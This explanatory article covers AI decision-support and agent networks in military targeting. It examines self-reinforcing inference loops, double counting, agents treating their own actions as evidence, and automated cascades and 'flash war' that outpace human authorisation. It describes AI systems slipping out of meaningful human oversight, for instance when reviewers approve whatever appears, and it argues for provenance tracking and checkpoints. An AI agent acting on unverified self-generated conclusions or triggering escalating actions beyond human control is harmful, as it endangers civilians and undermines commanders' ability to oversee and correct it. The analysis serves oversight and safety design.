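# Military decision-support systems that act on their own inferences: automated action, cascades and human authorisation

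## What these systems do, and where their own output comes back as input

A military decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or plans to a commander, but is not itself a weapon. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military uses of AI, armed forces have used such software since the 1970s. Early programs followed decision trees that experts wrote by hand. Current ones learn from data. They label objects in drone video, search intercepted messages, rank possible targets and match each target with a gun or an aircraft. US forces do much of this work in Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that had more than 100,000 users by September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

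In June 2026 the Pentagon announced a network of agents for the same work. An agent is software, now usually built on a language model, that pursues a task over many steps and can use tools or other systems. Agents can read intelligence feeds continuously and turn what they find into proposals within seconds. The danger is that an agent's conclusion may come back to it hours later, through its own notes or another unit's database, looking like a new report. Other programs may have acted on the conclusion in the meantime. The target may then look well supported to the officer who has to approve a strike, because the items on the screen all agree.

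### Advising and acting

Blanchard and Bruun's 2025 report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, distinguishes autonomous weapons from decision-support systems by who carries out the decision. Once switched on, an autonomous weapon can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. A decision-support system describes a situation, predicts how it will develop or recommends a course of action, and a person then decides whether to act.

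An autonomous weapon that classes a civilian as a combatant attacks unless something prevents it, whereas the same error in a decision-support system leads to harm only if a person accepts the output and acts on it. Preventing harm from decision-support errors therefore depends on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the output.

Whether a system only advises or also acts can depend on its settings. The US Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages on its own. Blanchard and Bruun add that a decision-support system becomes a *de facto* autonomous weapon, with no change to its software, when an operator habitually and passively approves whatever appears.

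Blanchard and Bruun divide targeting into four phases: setting objectives, finding and listing targets, carrying out the attack, and assessing the result. Decision-support systems can work in all four, while autonomous weapons work only in the attack phase. The same decision-support software may therefore help choose a target and later help judge whether the strike succeeded.

### One target, from sensor to damage assessment

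Suppose a drone films a two-storey building at the edge of a town. Four trucks arrive after dark, and a listening post picks up short radio bursts from the same street. These are sensor reports, and nobody has drawn a conclusion from them yet.

The system places both reports on one map with whatever else it holds on the area. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and has used more since. Computer-vision models search the video and draw a yellow box around anything that resembles a target. The combined picture therefore already includes a model's interpretation of the footage as well as the footage itself, although analysts can check the labels.

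The software then takes a larger step and labels a building a command post, because trucks at night, radio bursts and the signal of a phone that an enemy officer once carried fit that pattern. The label is an inference, a conclusion drawn from data, and no sensor or person has observed a commander inside. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University cautioned in 2025 that such predictions differ from those based on physical laws, because analysts lack both accurate models of human behaviour and directly observed data about it.

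The building now joins a list of possible targets, ranked by priority, and the software can propose ways to strike each one. CSIS describes public Pentagon demonstrations of Maven in which a user picks a detected target, compares nearby aircraft or launchers by time to strike, distance and fuel, and orders the strike from the same screen. According to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), once a person has approved the strike, Maven automatically sends the target data and the fire order to an artillery unit.

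After the strike, the user watches the building through the surveillance feeds, and a person or program assesses whether the command post is out of action. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that US forces plan air strikes in a 72-hour cycle, in which mission reports feed into the next prioritised target list. The results of one strike therefore already influenced the choice of later targets before anyone added agents. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think language models and agents could speed up both the mission reports and the damage assessments.

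### Agent Network

The Pentagon's new project puts agents along most of this path. The Department of War, the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense, says the project covers everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. The department's press release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, says the agents will "continuously scan defense intelligence and operational systems" and give commanders clearly presented options "within seconds". The project builds on Palantir's work on Maven, and a smaller company, Lumbra, supplies software to coordinate the agents. The US commands for the Pacific, Europe, and Central and South America are partners. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, lists "predictive targeting" among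 the tasks the department has in mind for its "human-supervised" agents.

The department also states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders stay in charge of every decision. This makes it decision support under Blanchard and Bruun's definitions. But the assurance is about the final steps, and it leaves open who, if anyone, approves the earlier steps of labelling the building, storing the label, passing it to another agent and dropping the possibility that the trucks belong to a bakery. A commander may choose freely among three ways of striking a command post without having had any part in concluding that the building is a command post.

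Supervising those earlier steps would mean keeping track of the agents. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* cites a defence intelligence security official who was enthusiastic about letting staff build their own agents, but who said that following how every agent performs is a major challenge and that governing them all will be nearly impossible. The official, who is unnamed and outside the Agent Network programme, was talking about agents across the whole department. The remark is therefore evidence of how quickly agents are multiplying there, and weaker evidence about the controls on this network.

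### Where output returns as input

Self-generated data are inferences, summaries, labels, predictions or records of action that a system produces and later takes in as input. This can happen at four places on the building's path.

One way an agent's output comes back as input is through its memory. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at a time, so an agent that runs for days has to keep notes and reread them. At two in the morning it might write "probable command post, trucks and radio activity". At six it might combine that note with a new sighting of a truck and write a summary that omits the word "probable", although the summary is based only on the new truck and the agent's earlier guess. The department has not explained in its release how Agent Network's agents store or label their conclusions.

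A shared database spreads the label to more users. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a decision-support system as built around a continuously updated "knowledge base", which it shares with other authorised users, sometimes as automated summaries. They list intelligence reports, orders, briefings and planning documents among the system's inputs, and situation updates, mission reports and orders among the things it can produce automatically. Because the two lists overlap, such a system can take in documents it wrote itself during routine use. In the example, a second unit looks up the building, finds "command post", and flags a van that stops there as an enemy vehicle. The next day, the van's visits, now recorded as those of an enemy vehicle, count as further evidence that the building is a command post.

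There are still good reasons to share a database. It replaces the separate spreadsheets and slides kept by each headquarters, which can become inconsistent, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that such errors can also kill civilians or friendly troops.

A system's output can also come back to it through reports from other agents. CSIS describes examples that Palantir published in March 2026, in which Maven took in object detections from an outside AI system and passed them to language-model agents for questions and analysis. In another example, an agent used detections from drone sensors to recommend next steps. Information flows in only one direction in these examples. Problems arise when the second agent's report returns to the first, or when two agents analyse the same drone footage and file separate reports. A reader of both may take them for two sources. Engineers call it double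 counting, or data incest, when one piece of information is treated as several independent ones because it arrives by several routes.

Damage assessment is the hardest case because the system's returning output looks like independent evidence. The software proposed the strike because it inferred from radio bursts that the building was a command post. When the bursts stop after the strike, the same software infers that it has destroyed a command post, but they would also have stopped if the building had been a taxi firm's dispatch office. Unless someone inspects the rubble or has a source that doesn't depend on the original inference, the assessment confirms both the label and the method behind it. Similar buildings will then rank higher on the next list.

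Like human analysts, these systems need to build on earlier conclusions to be useful. The error lies in counting an old conclusion as new evidence. A record of provenance, meaning where each piece of data came from and what was derived from it, would in principle let the software or the analyst tell the two apart. The public accounts of Maven and Agent Network show that output can travel by at least some of these routes, but not how often it does or whether its provenance travels with it.

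### The worry about a self-referential loop

In *Losing the Loop* (April 2026), Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University argue that as software takes over the filtering and ranking of information, the human shifts from decision-maker to supervisor. When the software performs well, the supervisor questions it less. They add that the data systems that informed a decision also filter what commanders learn about its effects, so outcomes are "inferred rather than directly observed". Without continuous checking against the outside world, commanders come to judge success by how internally consistent the model's picture is. They warn that acting on "incomplete or recursively validated data" raises the risk of escalation, and that the decision loop "becomes self-referential", reinforcing its own assumptions.

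They also explain why the checking might lapse. Validation takes time, and armed forces adopt the system to save time, so a force under pressure will be tempted to skip validation.

Part of this worry predates AI agents. *Algorithms of war* (2023), an article from the International Committee of the Red Cross, warned that once several layers of machine analysis accumulate, tracing an error in the final output to its source "becomes almost impossible". Annett and Giordano add that an error can also re-enter the system as input. Their short essay describes a possible mechanism but reports no incidents or measurements, so evidence for it has to come from elsewhere.

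### Three ways to authorise

How much a human can do about such an error depends on when the human decides. Human authorisation is a person's decision to permit an action, and it comes in three forms. With a person *in the loop*, the system waits for approval before it acts, as Patriot does in manual mode. With a person *on the loop*, the system acts unless somebody stops it. With authorisation *in advance*, a commander approves a type of target, an area and a period, and the machine applies that decision to particular cases. The forms can be combined. For example, an operator may supervise a weapon, and be able to halt it, while it works within limits a commander set earlier.

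In the second part of their essay, Annett and Giordano arrange human roles by five levels of autonomy. At the lower levels, a person makes the decisions, relying more on options prepared by the machine as the level rises. At the middle levels, the person oversees the system and can intervene. At the top, people exercise authority through the system's design and rules set in advance. Annett and Giordano propose mandatory human checkpoints at set escalation thresholds, along with decision logs that an auditor can follow.

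These categories have a weakness when applied to decision support. DiNapoli (2026) argues in *The End of the Loop* that the loop was a helpful idea for simpler, linear systems but is no longer useful now that systems are more complex. The building example shows why one might think so. A person is in the loop for the strike and may be on the loop for the yellow box, with the chance to correct its label, but there may be no person at all checking the summary that dropped the word "probable". Calling the whole arrangement "in the loop" describes the last step accurately but doesn't show how much human oversight the earlier steps had.

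Arthur Holland Michel argues in the ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* that one complex system can merge stages of analysis that each used to involve people into a single output, which the user can only approve or reject. Instead of judging a building, for example, the user then judges only whether to rely on the software.

### What has to be true for the danger to be real

Annett and Giordano's argument runs together three questions that need different evidence.

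Whether an inference is sound depends on how the system weighs its inputs, and in particular on whether it gives a conclusion extra weight because that conclusion has come back as input. An unsound inference may do no damage if nobody acts on it.

A label the system infers may trigger other automated steps before anyone considers a strike. For instance, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco suggest that Maven could update a draft ammunition order whenever the firing plan changes. Trucks and shells would then be ready to move because of a proposed target, though a commander would still have to send the order. These further steps can do harm even when the label is correct, because an opponent may respond to the movement.

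Specialists disagree about whether the human check works. The CSIS paper says that Maven makes the review of AI labels quick and straightforward, and that it can speed up targeting without loss of rigour. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco fear that officers will cross-check less because they assume the system "already cross-checks everything". That would be a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and overlook evidence against it. Both could be right, since officers may skip a check even when it is easy. Even a diligent reviewer will miss a circular inference if the sources on the screen all derive from one guess and nothing marks them as related.

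The evidence also has to concern the type of system in question. Wood and colleagues argue that criticism of one type of military AI often doesn't apply to another. The main concern about a missile that selects its target in the last moments of flight is reliability, while software that nominates targets also raises the concern that people are handing over a decision about who may die. They note that software that only processes intelligence can make the same errors as software that nominates targets, but the consequences differ because the outputs do. Maven contains several of these types, so a test in which a language model relies on its own earlier mistakes reveals little about the vision model that drew the yellow box. A good accuracy score for the vision model also doesn't ensure that an agent later in the process will count each detection only once.

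## Theory: why a system that learns from its own output becomes falsely certain

An agent that counts one detection twice makes an arithmetic error whose size follows from probability theory. A system can also become falsely certain by treating its own decision as evidence about the world, or by collecting evidence only where its earlier conclusions led it to look. All three errors can occur while every sensor and program works as designed. Each has a remedy, but it requires information that a busy headquarters may not have kept.

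### Counting one report several times

Suppose one in ten sites of a certain kind hides a missile launcher, and an image classifier reports a launcher at one of them. The classifier flags 80% of the sites with launchers and 20% of those without, so the report is four times as likely if a launcher is there. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, therefore multiplies the odds of a launcher by four, from 1:9 to 4:9, which is a probability of 31%.

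An hour later the same report appears as a line in another unit's summary. Software that treats it as a new report multiplies the odds by four again and gets 16 to 9, or 64%. A third appearance, perhaps in the agent's own notes, makes the odds 64 to 9, or 88%. The estimate has gone from probably harmless to very probably a launcher, although no sensor has observed the site since the first report.

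Three classifiers with independent errors would justify the 88%, so nobody can spot the mistake by looking at the final figure. The software went wrong when it used a factor of four for the second report. The correct factor is

P(second report | first report, launcher) ÷ P(second report | first report, no launcher)

An exact copy will match the original whether or not there is a launcher, so its factor is 1 and the odds should not change. A second analyst who studies the same footage is usually an intermediate case. She may notice something the first analyst missed, but she can't see what the camera failed to capture. Working out her factor requires knowing that she used the same footage.

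Repetition also gives reassuring reports more weight. Suppose a report is four times as likely if the site is harmless as if it holds a launcher. The probability of a launcher falls from 10% to 2.7% if the software counts the report once, but to 0.2% if it counts it three times, and a real launcher may then drop off the list.

*Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (Hamdi and Krishnamurthy, 2013) shows how such copies arise unintentionally. A diner gives a restaurant a poor rating online. A second diner, influenced by that rating, also gives a poor one. The first diner returns, sees that somebody agrees, and enters another poor rating with more confidence, although the second diner's opinion was partly based on his own.

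Software agents can also count the same observation twice. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) describes agents that share a running estimate. Each agent adds its own observation to the estimate and broadcasts the result. Double counting occurs if an agent later picks up an estimate that already includes its observation and adds that observation again.

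Agreement among agents can mislead even when none of them counts any evidence twice. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents* considers agents that decide one after another, each seeing the earlier decisions but not the observations behind them. It proves that, with probability 1, every agent from some point on makes the same decision, whatever it observes.

In a simple example, each agent's observations are right 80% of the time and each agent starts from even odds on whether a launcher is present. If the first two agents both announce a launcher, a third whose own sensor indicates no launcher still estimates an 80% chance that there is one. It therefore announces a launcher, and so does every later agent. An officer who sees twelve agents agree then has evidence from only two of them. If agents follow their own sensors when the odds are even, the group settles on the wrong answer about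 one time in seventeen, however many agents join. If the agents shared their observations instead of their conclusions, errors would become rarer as more agents joined.

### When nobody knows how two estimates are related

Double counting also affects estimates of position. Engineers describe the uncertainty of a position by its variance, the average squared error. Suppose two independent estimates each have a variance of 100 square metres, which means a typical error of 10 metres. To combine them, engineers add the reciprocals of the variances, so 1/100 + 1/100 = 1/50, and the new variance is 50, a typical error of about 7 metres. If the second estimate is a copy of the first, the rule still gives 50, but the true variance remains 100. Combining ten copies would reduce the reported error to about 3 metres, although the estimate would be no nearer to the launcher.

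*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists three settings in which this happens: combining tracks from separate trackers, decentralised networks, and reusing an old map as a starting point. Air-defence networks also combine tracks. Accident inquiries have found false radar tracks in these networks, though other faults can also produce false tracks.

Covariance intersection is a method for combining estimates safely when nobody knows how far they share the same errors. For two estimates x₁ and x₂ of a single coordinate, with variances P₁ and P₂, it gives

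1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂

x = P[ωx₁/P₁ + (1 − ω)x₂/P₂]

where ω is a weight between 0 and 1, usually the one that makes the resulting uncertainty smallest. Because the two weights add up to one, a copy can't add to the total. With both variances at 100, the result is 100 for every choice of ω. In more than one dimension, P becomes a covariance matrix, which also records the directions in which the errors lie, and the reciprocals become matrix inverses. For a yes-or-no label such as "launcher", the analogous step is to average the logarithms of the two agents' odds, which leaves two copies of 31% at 31%.

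Covariance intersection guarantees that the reported variance does not understate the real error, whatever the hidden correlation, as long as neither input's variance was already too low. If an earlier agent in a chain has combined two copies of the same estimate and reported a variance of 50 instead of 100, using covariance intersection later in the chain can't correct the error.

Covariance intersection loses information in exchange for this guarantee. If the two estimates are independent, the correct variance is 50, but the method still reports 100. *State Estimation* (2026) explains that the method treats all the data as totally correlated, so it can't use any independent information they contain. For a single coordinate, it just keeps the better of the two estimates.

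Covariance intersection does better when the sources are accurate in different directions. If one sensor has a variance of 100 east to west and 400 north to south, and another has the reverse, covariance intersection gives a variance of 160 in each direction, while 80 would be justified if the sources were independent. Graf (2026), in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, attributes this kind of gap to not knowing the correlation. He adds that measuring the correlation requires errors from both sources at the same moments. Similar error patterns are not enough, since two independent sensors can have identical ones.

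Excessive caution can also do harm in war. A commander may wait for another look while the launcher fires, or use more shells to cover a larger area. Designers therefore try to restrict covariance intersection to the inputs that need it. *Covariance Intersection-based Invariant Kalman Filtering for Distributed Pose Estimation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies it to the estimates a robot receives from its neighbours, which may already contain the robot's own. It uses an ordinary filter for the robot's measurements of known landmarks, because the errors in those measurements are independent.

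Chang, Chen and Mehta (2021), in *Resilient and Consistent Multirobot Cooperative Localization with Covariance Intersection*, also use covariance intersection only for communication between robots. They found accuracy comparable to that of a centralised system. The established alternative is to track every correlation exactly, but all the robots must then communicate with one another after each observation. Chang and colleagues point out that a single failed message voids the guarantee, and designers of a military network have to expect jamming to block some messages.

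### Subtracting what arrived twice

Hamdi and Krishnamurthy propose removing the repeats exactly. Logarithms turn the multiplications in Bayes' rule into additions, so an agent's belief becomes a sum of contributions, one from each agent whose information has reached it. A network administrator, which could be a program, combines the incoming beliefs with weights chosen so that every contribution appears once. For the agent at step n, the weights are

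wₙ = tₙ((Tₙ₋₁)′)⁻¹

Here tₙ is a row of ones and zeros showing which earlier steps could have influenced this one, directly or indirectly, and Tₙ₋₁ is a table of the same information for all the earlier steps.

In one of their examples, agents 1 and 2 both inform agents 3 and 4, which in turn inform agent 5. Agent 5's weights on the beliefs of agents 1 to 4 are −1, −1, 1 and 1. It adds the beliefs of agents 3 and 4, then subtracts those of agents 1 and 2, because they reached it through both agents 3 and 4.

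Suppose agent 1's drone report multiplies the odds of a launcher by 4, agent 2's radio intercept doubles them, and agents 3 and 4 only pass on summaries of both reports. Each summary then carries a factor of 8. Multiplying the two summaries' factors counts each report twice and gives 64, which raises a starting probability of 10% to 88%. Counting each report once gives a factor of 8 and a probability of 47%.

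Agent 5 can divide out the repeats only if it has them. Hamdi and Krishnamurthy show that exact removal is possible if and only if every agent with a nonzero weight links directly to the agent removing the repeats. In a second version of the network, agent 2 has no link to agent 5, so exact removal fails.

The administrator also has to know who told whom and when, and Hamdi and Krishnamurthy leave aside networks whose structure the administrator doesn't know. The algorithm treats one agent at two in the morning and the same agent at six as separate points on the map of communications, so it can detect when an agent's own note comes back to it. Their method also estimates a fact that stays fixed, whereas a mobile launcher changes position. Their agents choose from a fixed list of actions, so the administrator can calculate what each action implies and subtract information that has already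 been counted, which would be harder to do with a paragraph written by a language model.

*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends provenance tracking and cross-checks between agents. Provenance tracking could show which agents passed information to which. But a defence official has already called following every agent's performance a major challenge, and a record of every message behind every conclusion would be even more detailed. Where no such record exists, designers can use covariance intersection instead and accept its conservative estimates.

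### Taking one's own action as evidence

A system's own action can mislead it even when no report circulates twice. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), a technical report from the AI company DeepMind, illustrates this with a game. A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box holds a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A model learns from records of the expert's games, but the records leave out what the expert knew.

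When the model only watches the expert, it correctly infers where the prize is. If the expert opens box 1, the prize must be in box 1. In symbols, P(θ | a) = 1 when θ = a, where θ is the prize's location and a is the box opened.

Then the model plays the game itself. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. If it treats its own choice as it treated the expert's, it infers that the prize is in box 1 and predicts a win with certainty, although the real chance is one half.

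The correct calculation uses P(θ | do(a)), the probability of θ when somebody has set the action from outside. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) explains the difference with a farmer's sprinkler. How long the sprinkler normally runs depends on the season, so the farmer can infer something about the time of year from finding it running, but not from turning it on by hand. Likewise, opening a box without knowing where the prize is provides no information about its location, so P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ) = 1/2.

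The model may still learn from what it finds inside. If o is the content of the box, the two ways of updating are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

They differ only in the term P(a | θ), the chance that the expert would take action a if θ were true. The model has to leave that term out when it chose the action itself.

In targeting, the experts might be officers who had a human source that the database didn't record. Suppose they proposed strikes on 90% of the sites that held launchers and 5% of those that didn't. In those records, a proposal correctly multiplies the odds of a launcher by 18. An agent that has only the classifier's report estimates a 31% chance of a launcher and lists a strike among its options. If it later treats that proposal as an officer's, the odds rise from 4:9 to 72:9, and its estimate rises to 89%. If it treats the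 proposal as its own action, do(a), the estimate stays at 31%.

The delusion may persist for some time despite contrary evidence. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, one paying out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert in the training data picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. In one run of twenty rounds, a model that imitated this expert and treated its own choices as evidence picked machine 3 nineteen times, although machine 1 was the best and machine 3 paid out only five times. In a second run it settled mostly on machine 2, and in a third it found machine 1. When the model treated its choices as interventions instead, it ended up mainly on machine 1 in all three runs.

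The six short runs are only an illustration, but arithmetic explains their results. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, so when the model counts its own choice of machine 3 as evidence, the odds of machine 3 being the best against any other machine rise sixfold. If machine 3 then fails to pay out, those odds fall by only a factor of three, which leaves them twice as high as before the choice. A targeting agent with the same fault could send a drone to a suspected launcher, find nothing, and become more certain that the launcher was there.

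Language models can make this error because both their evidence and their actions are text. Ortega and colleagues note that a plain sequence model treats the words it wrote the same way as the words it received. Chat systems now mark which turns the model wrote, but that mark may be lost when an agent's conclusion enters a shared database under a unit's name.

Training can remove the delusion. In what Ortega and colleagues call counterfactual teaching, the model acts, and an expert who knows the hidden fact then shows what they would have done. Training moves the model towards the expert's choice, while the game continues from the model's own action. The expert has to be available during training, because recorded demonstrations don't show how the expert would have continued after a different move by the model. To train from recordings alone, designers would have to make assumptions about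 what the expert knew.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) gives a more optimistic account, in which a model first learns the structure of a task from records and then needs only a little further training, on the right distribution of actions, to lose the delusion. Targeting may provide little of the feedback this training needs, because nobody may ever establish what a destroyed building contained.

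The delusion does not arise if the model observes the hidden fact before it acts, because its action then adds no information and both calculations give the same prediction. Nor does it arise if the officers in the records used only information that the model also has, because their decisions then depend on no hidden fact that the model could infer. Rich observations nearly prevent it too. For example, if clear imagery shows a launcher with its missile raised, a proposal adds little information.

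Whether the record of an action is good evidence for a fact also depends on causal order. It is good evidence when the action causes the fact. For example, an agent that has ordered a battery to move has some reason to believe that the battery is moving.

### Looking only where one predicted

A system might count every report once, ignore its own proposals, and still go wrong because of where it chooses to look. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proved this for a model of software that uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. Officers discover crime only where they go, and their discoveries enter the records that direct the next patrol.

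The model is an urn containing red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each day somebody draws a ball and puts it back, and an officer goes to the area it represents. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in. The proportion of red balls is both the system's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the next patrol goes to A.

If the two areas have equal crime rates, the proportion settles at a random value whose distribution depends only on the starting balls. With one ball of each colour at the start, every proportion from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If the crime rate is instead 10% in A and 11% in B, the share of patrols sent to B approaches 100% with probability 1, although a share in proportion to its crime would be only 52%.

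Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn with estimated rates of drug use in Oakland, California. Patrols allocated in proportion to drug use would have gone to the busier of two areas 56.7% of the time, but the urn moved towards sending them there 100% of the time. Calls from residents dampen the effect, because they come in whether or not a patrol is nearby. With calls and discoveries weighted equally, the paper's formula sends about 60% of patrols to the busier area. That error is much smaller, but the result depends on the generous assumption that calls reflect the true crime rate.

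*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) found a similar drift in a simulation of Baltimore, where patrols were more concentrated after about a year than on the first day. Both studies are simulations, so they show what the software could do under the assumed rates, not what any police force did.

The same problem arises with drones as with the patrols when earlier inferences determine where they fly. For example, drones might make ten flights a day for 100 days, nine of them each day over a northern valley where the software has inferred launchers and one over a southern valley. If the vision model raises an alarm on 10% of flights over each valley, the north produces 90 alarms and the south 10. Ranking the valleys by number of alarms would then send even more drones north. All the alarms could be false, because a vision model that sometimes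 mistakes a lorry for a launcher will make that mistake most often where the drones fly most often.

Each of those alarms is a new observation with an accurate record of its source, so a check for double counting would detect no error. But the ranking leaves out the number of flights that found nothing.

Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that discards discoveries in proportion to how often one looks. If 90% of patrols go to one area and 10% to another, the software drops 90% of the incidents they discover in the first and 10% in the second. Applied to the valleys, this leaves nine alarms in each. The method is a random version of Horvitz-Thompson weighting, in which survey statisticians weight each observation in inverse proportion to the chance of collecting it.

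In the simulations, the corrected urn appeared to converge on the true shares. Ensign and colleagues also filtered the data going into PredPol, a commercial policing program, without changing the program. Its predictions then fluctuated around the right ratio, though they remained noisy.

A similar correction for surveillance would need a log of where each sensor was sent, including flights that found nothing, and how likely the software was to send it there. Every site would also need some chance of being observed, because if every drone goes to the top-ranked sites, there are no observations from elsewhere to reweight. A commander would have to reserve some flights for low-ranked sites, which is hard to justify when drones are scarce. Sources that the software doesn't direct, such as a radar that registers actual launches, could serve the same purpose as the residents' calls.

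The analogy with policing is loose in one respect, because the urn model assumes that crime rates stay fixed, whereas launcher crews can leave a valley that drones are watching. If the software keeps only a tally of alarms, as the basic urn model does, it may keep sending drones there after the crews have left.

### How this differs from model collapse

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines model collapse as a decline in the performance of generative models as developers train each new generation on more and more synthetic data. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes what happens when models learn from data that earlier models generated. Discussions of AI systems that consume their own output often use the term, but it refers to a different problem from the false certainty discussed here.

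*Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) criticises researchers' inconsistent use of the term "model collapse". Some use it for an early stage, in which the model loses rare cases, and others for a late stage, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data.

In either sense, collapse results from retraining, which changes the model itself. Double counting and mistaking one's own action for evidence can occur within hours in a model that nobody retrains, because these errors come from the model's inputs and how it weighs them. Biased surveillance doesn't require retraining either, since a simple tally of alarms can direct the drones. PredPol is refitted to new records, but those records describe incidents that officers or residents noted, and the bias comes from where the officers went. A ban on synthetic training data would therefore leave a targeting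 system exposed to all three errors.

Ortega and colleagues observe that if a language model's text enters a later training set, relearning from it will only confirm the model's delusions. An armed force that retrained its vision model on the model's own unverified labels could have this problem in addition to the others.

### What the theory leaves open

These results are certain when their assumptions hold, but they don't show how often systems in the field meet those assumptions. Besides lacking details on provenance, public accounts of Agent Network don't show whether its agents learned from officers who knew things that weren't in the records, or whether anyone logs the flights that found nothing.

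The calculations also assume that the software applies Bayes' rule to whatever it receives. A language model might instead give a repeated claim more or less weight than the rule would. Finding the size of the effect in real agents requires experiments, and researchers have begun to measure how often agents reuse their own errors.

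## Theory and the market analogy: how automated actions set off further actions

A false label becomes more dangerous when software acts on it and other software responds. In the earlier example, the label "command post" might lead one program to send a second drone. If an enemy radar then switches on to track the drone, another program might report the radar as a new threat. A chain like this, in which one automated output or action triggers the next, is called a cascade, and a correct label can also start one.

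### How many actions follow from one

Mathematicians model such chains as branching processes. Suppose each automated action triggers r further ones on average. The first action triggers r more, those trigger r² between them, and so on. The expected total, including the first action, is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r), if r is below 1.

The total is two at r = 0.5 and ten at r = 0.9. When r is 1 or more, the total has no bound. Small changes in r therefore matter most near 1. For example, raising r from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total.

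Chains can still die out by luck when r is above 1. If r is 1.2 and the number of further actions each action triggers follows a Poisson distribution, about 69% of chains end by themselves. If five false alarms each started a chain in such a system, all five chains would die out about 15% of the time, and the force using it might conclude that the system was stable.

Researchers can estimate r where good records exist. Filimonov and Sornette did so for US stock-index futures in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (2012), using a model in which each price change can trigger others. Their estimate rose from about 0.3 in 1998 to at least 0.7 from 2007, and growth in trading activity did not explain the rise. By the formula, one price change caused by outside news would have led to a total of about 1.4 changes in 1998 and at least 3.3 from 2007. A similar estimate for a military network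 would require logs of which action triggered which.

### A reviewer who stops half of them

Suppose a person reviews every triggered action and stops half of them, judging each one independently. An r of 1.2 then falls to 0.6, and the expected total becomes 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5. At r = 1.2, stopping slightly more than one action in six is enough to keep the expected total finite, but at r = 3 the reviewer would have to stop more than two in three.

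The calculation fails if she sees only the system's own account of the situation. Every proposal then rests on the same label, so she approves or rejects all of them depending on whether she believes it. Suppose she believes it half the time. Each first-round proposal still has a 50% chance of rejection, as before. But when she believes the label, r stays at 1.2, and the expected total after twenty rounds is about 225 actions. The average over both cases is about 113, and it keeps growing with further rounds.

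Approving actions individually has another weakness, because the approved actions can still amplify one another. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) identifies this problem in a design for large networks of agents. The design has agents negotiate with the agents they directly depend on, and suspends an action if they can't agree. A separate authority then checks the action against policy. But if that authority took its facts from the agents' shared database, it would have the same problem as the reviewer who sees only what the system shows. The reviewer would do better with a source outside the system and a count of the actions that have already followed from the same label.

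### Flash war

In a war, some of the automated systems reacting to one another belong to the enemy. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, measures the danger of an autonomous system by the damage it could do before a person corrects it, which depends on its task and on how long the correction takes. Opposing systems increase this danger because they can react to each other faster than people can intervene, and because neither side can test its software against the other's when rivals don't share their algorithms. In *Foreign Policy* (2018), Scharre called the possible result a "flash war".

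*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) describes how a cascade might start. Two states in a crisis deploy swarms of armed drones close to each other. Each swarm's software has a split second to respond to signs of attack, and a side that waits may lose its swarm. One side's software misclassifies a glint of sunlight as a rocket flame and fires, and the other side's software fires back. During the Cold War, by contrast, officers who received false warnings of a nuclear attack had between ten minutes and several hours to check them.

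Altmann and Sauer also give a harmless example from commerce. In April 2011 two sellers' pricing programs drove the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon up to $23.7 million. The biologist Michael Eisen, who followed the prices, worked out that one program set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's and the other at 1.2706 times. Together they raised the price by about 27% each round.

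The same multiplication applies to two armed forces, A and B. If A's systems respond to each of B's actions with 1.5 actions on average, and B's respond to each of A's with 0.8, every full exchange multiplies the number of actions by 1.2. B's engineers could correctly report that their own system produces fewer actions than it responds to, even as the total grows. Neither side can calculate the growth without knowing the other's average response.

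Scharre wrote about autonomous weapons, as did Altmann and Sauer, but decision-support systems could produce a slower version of the chain reactions they describe. Raska (2025), in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, warns that AI can make the whole cycle of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting faster than humans can react. He adds that commanders may come to see nearly every event through several AI systems of varying reliability. In a fictional history by three US officers, Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), the United States and China fight a limited nuclear war although neither has deployed fully autonomous weapons.

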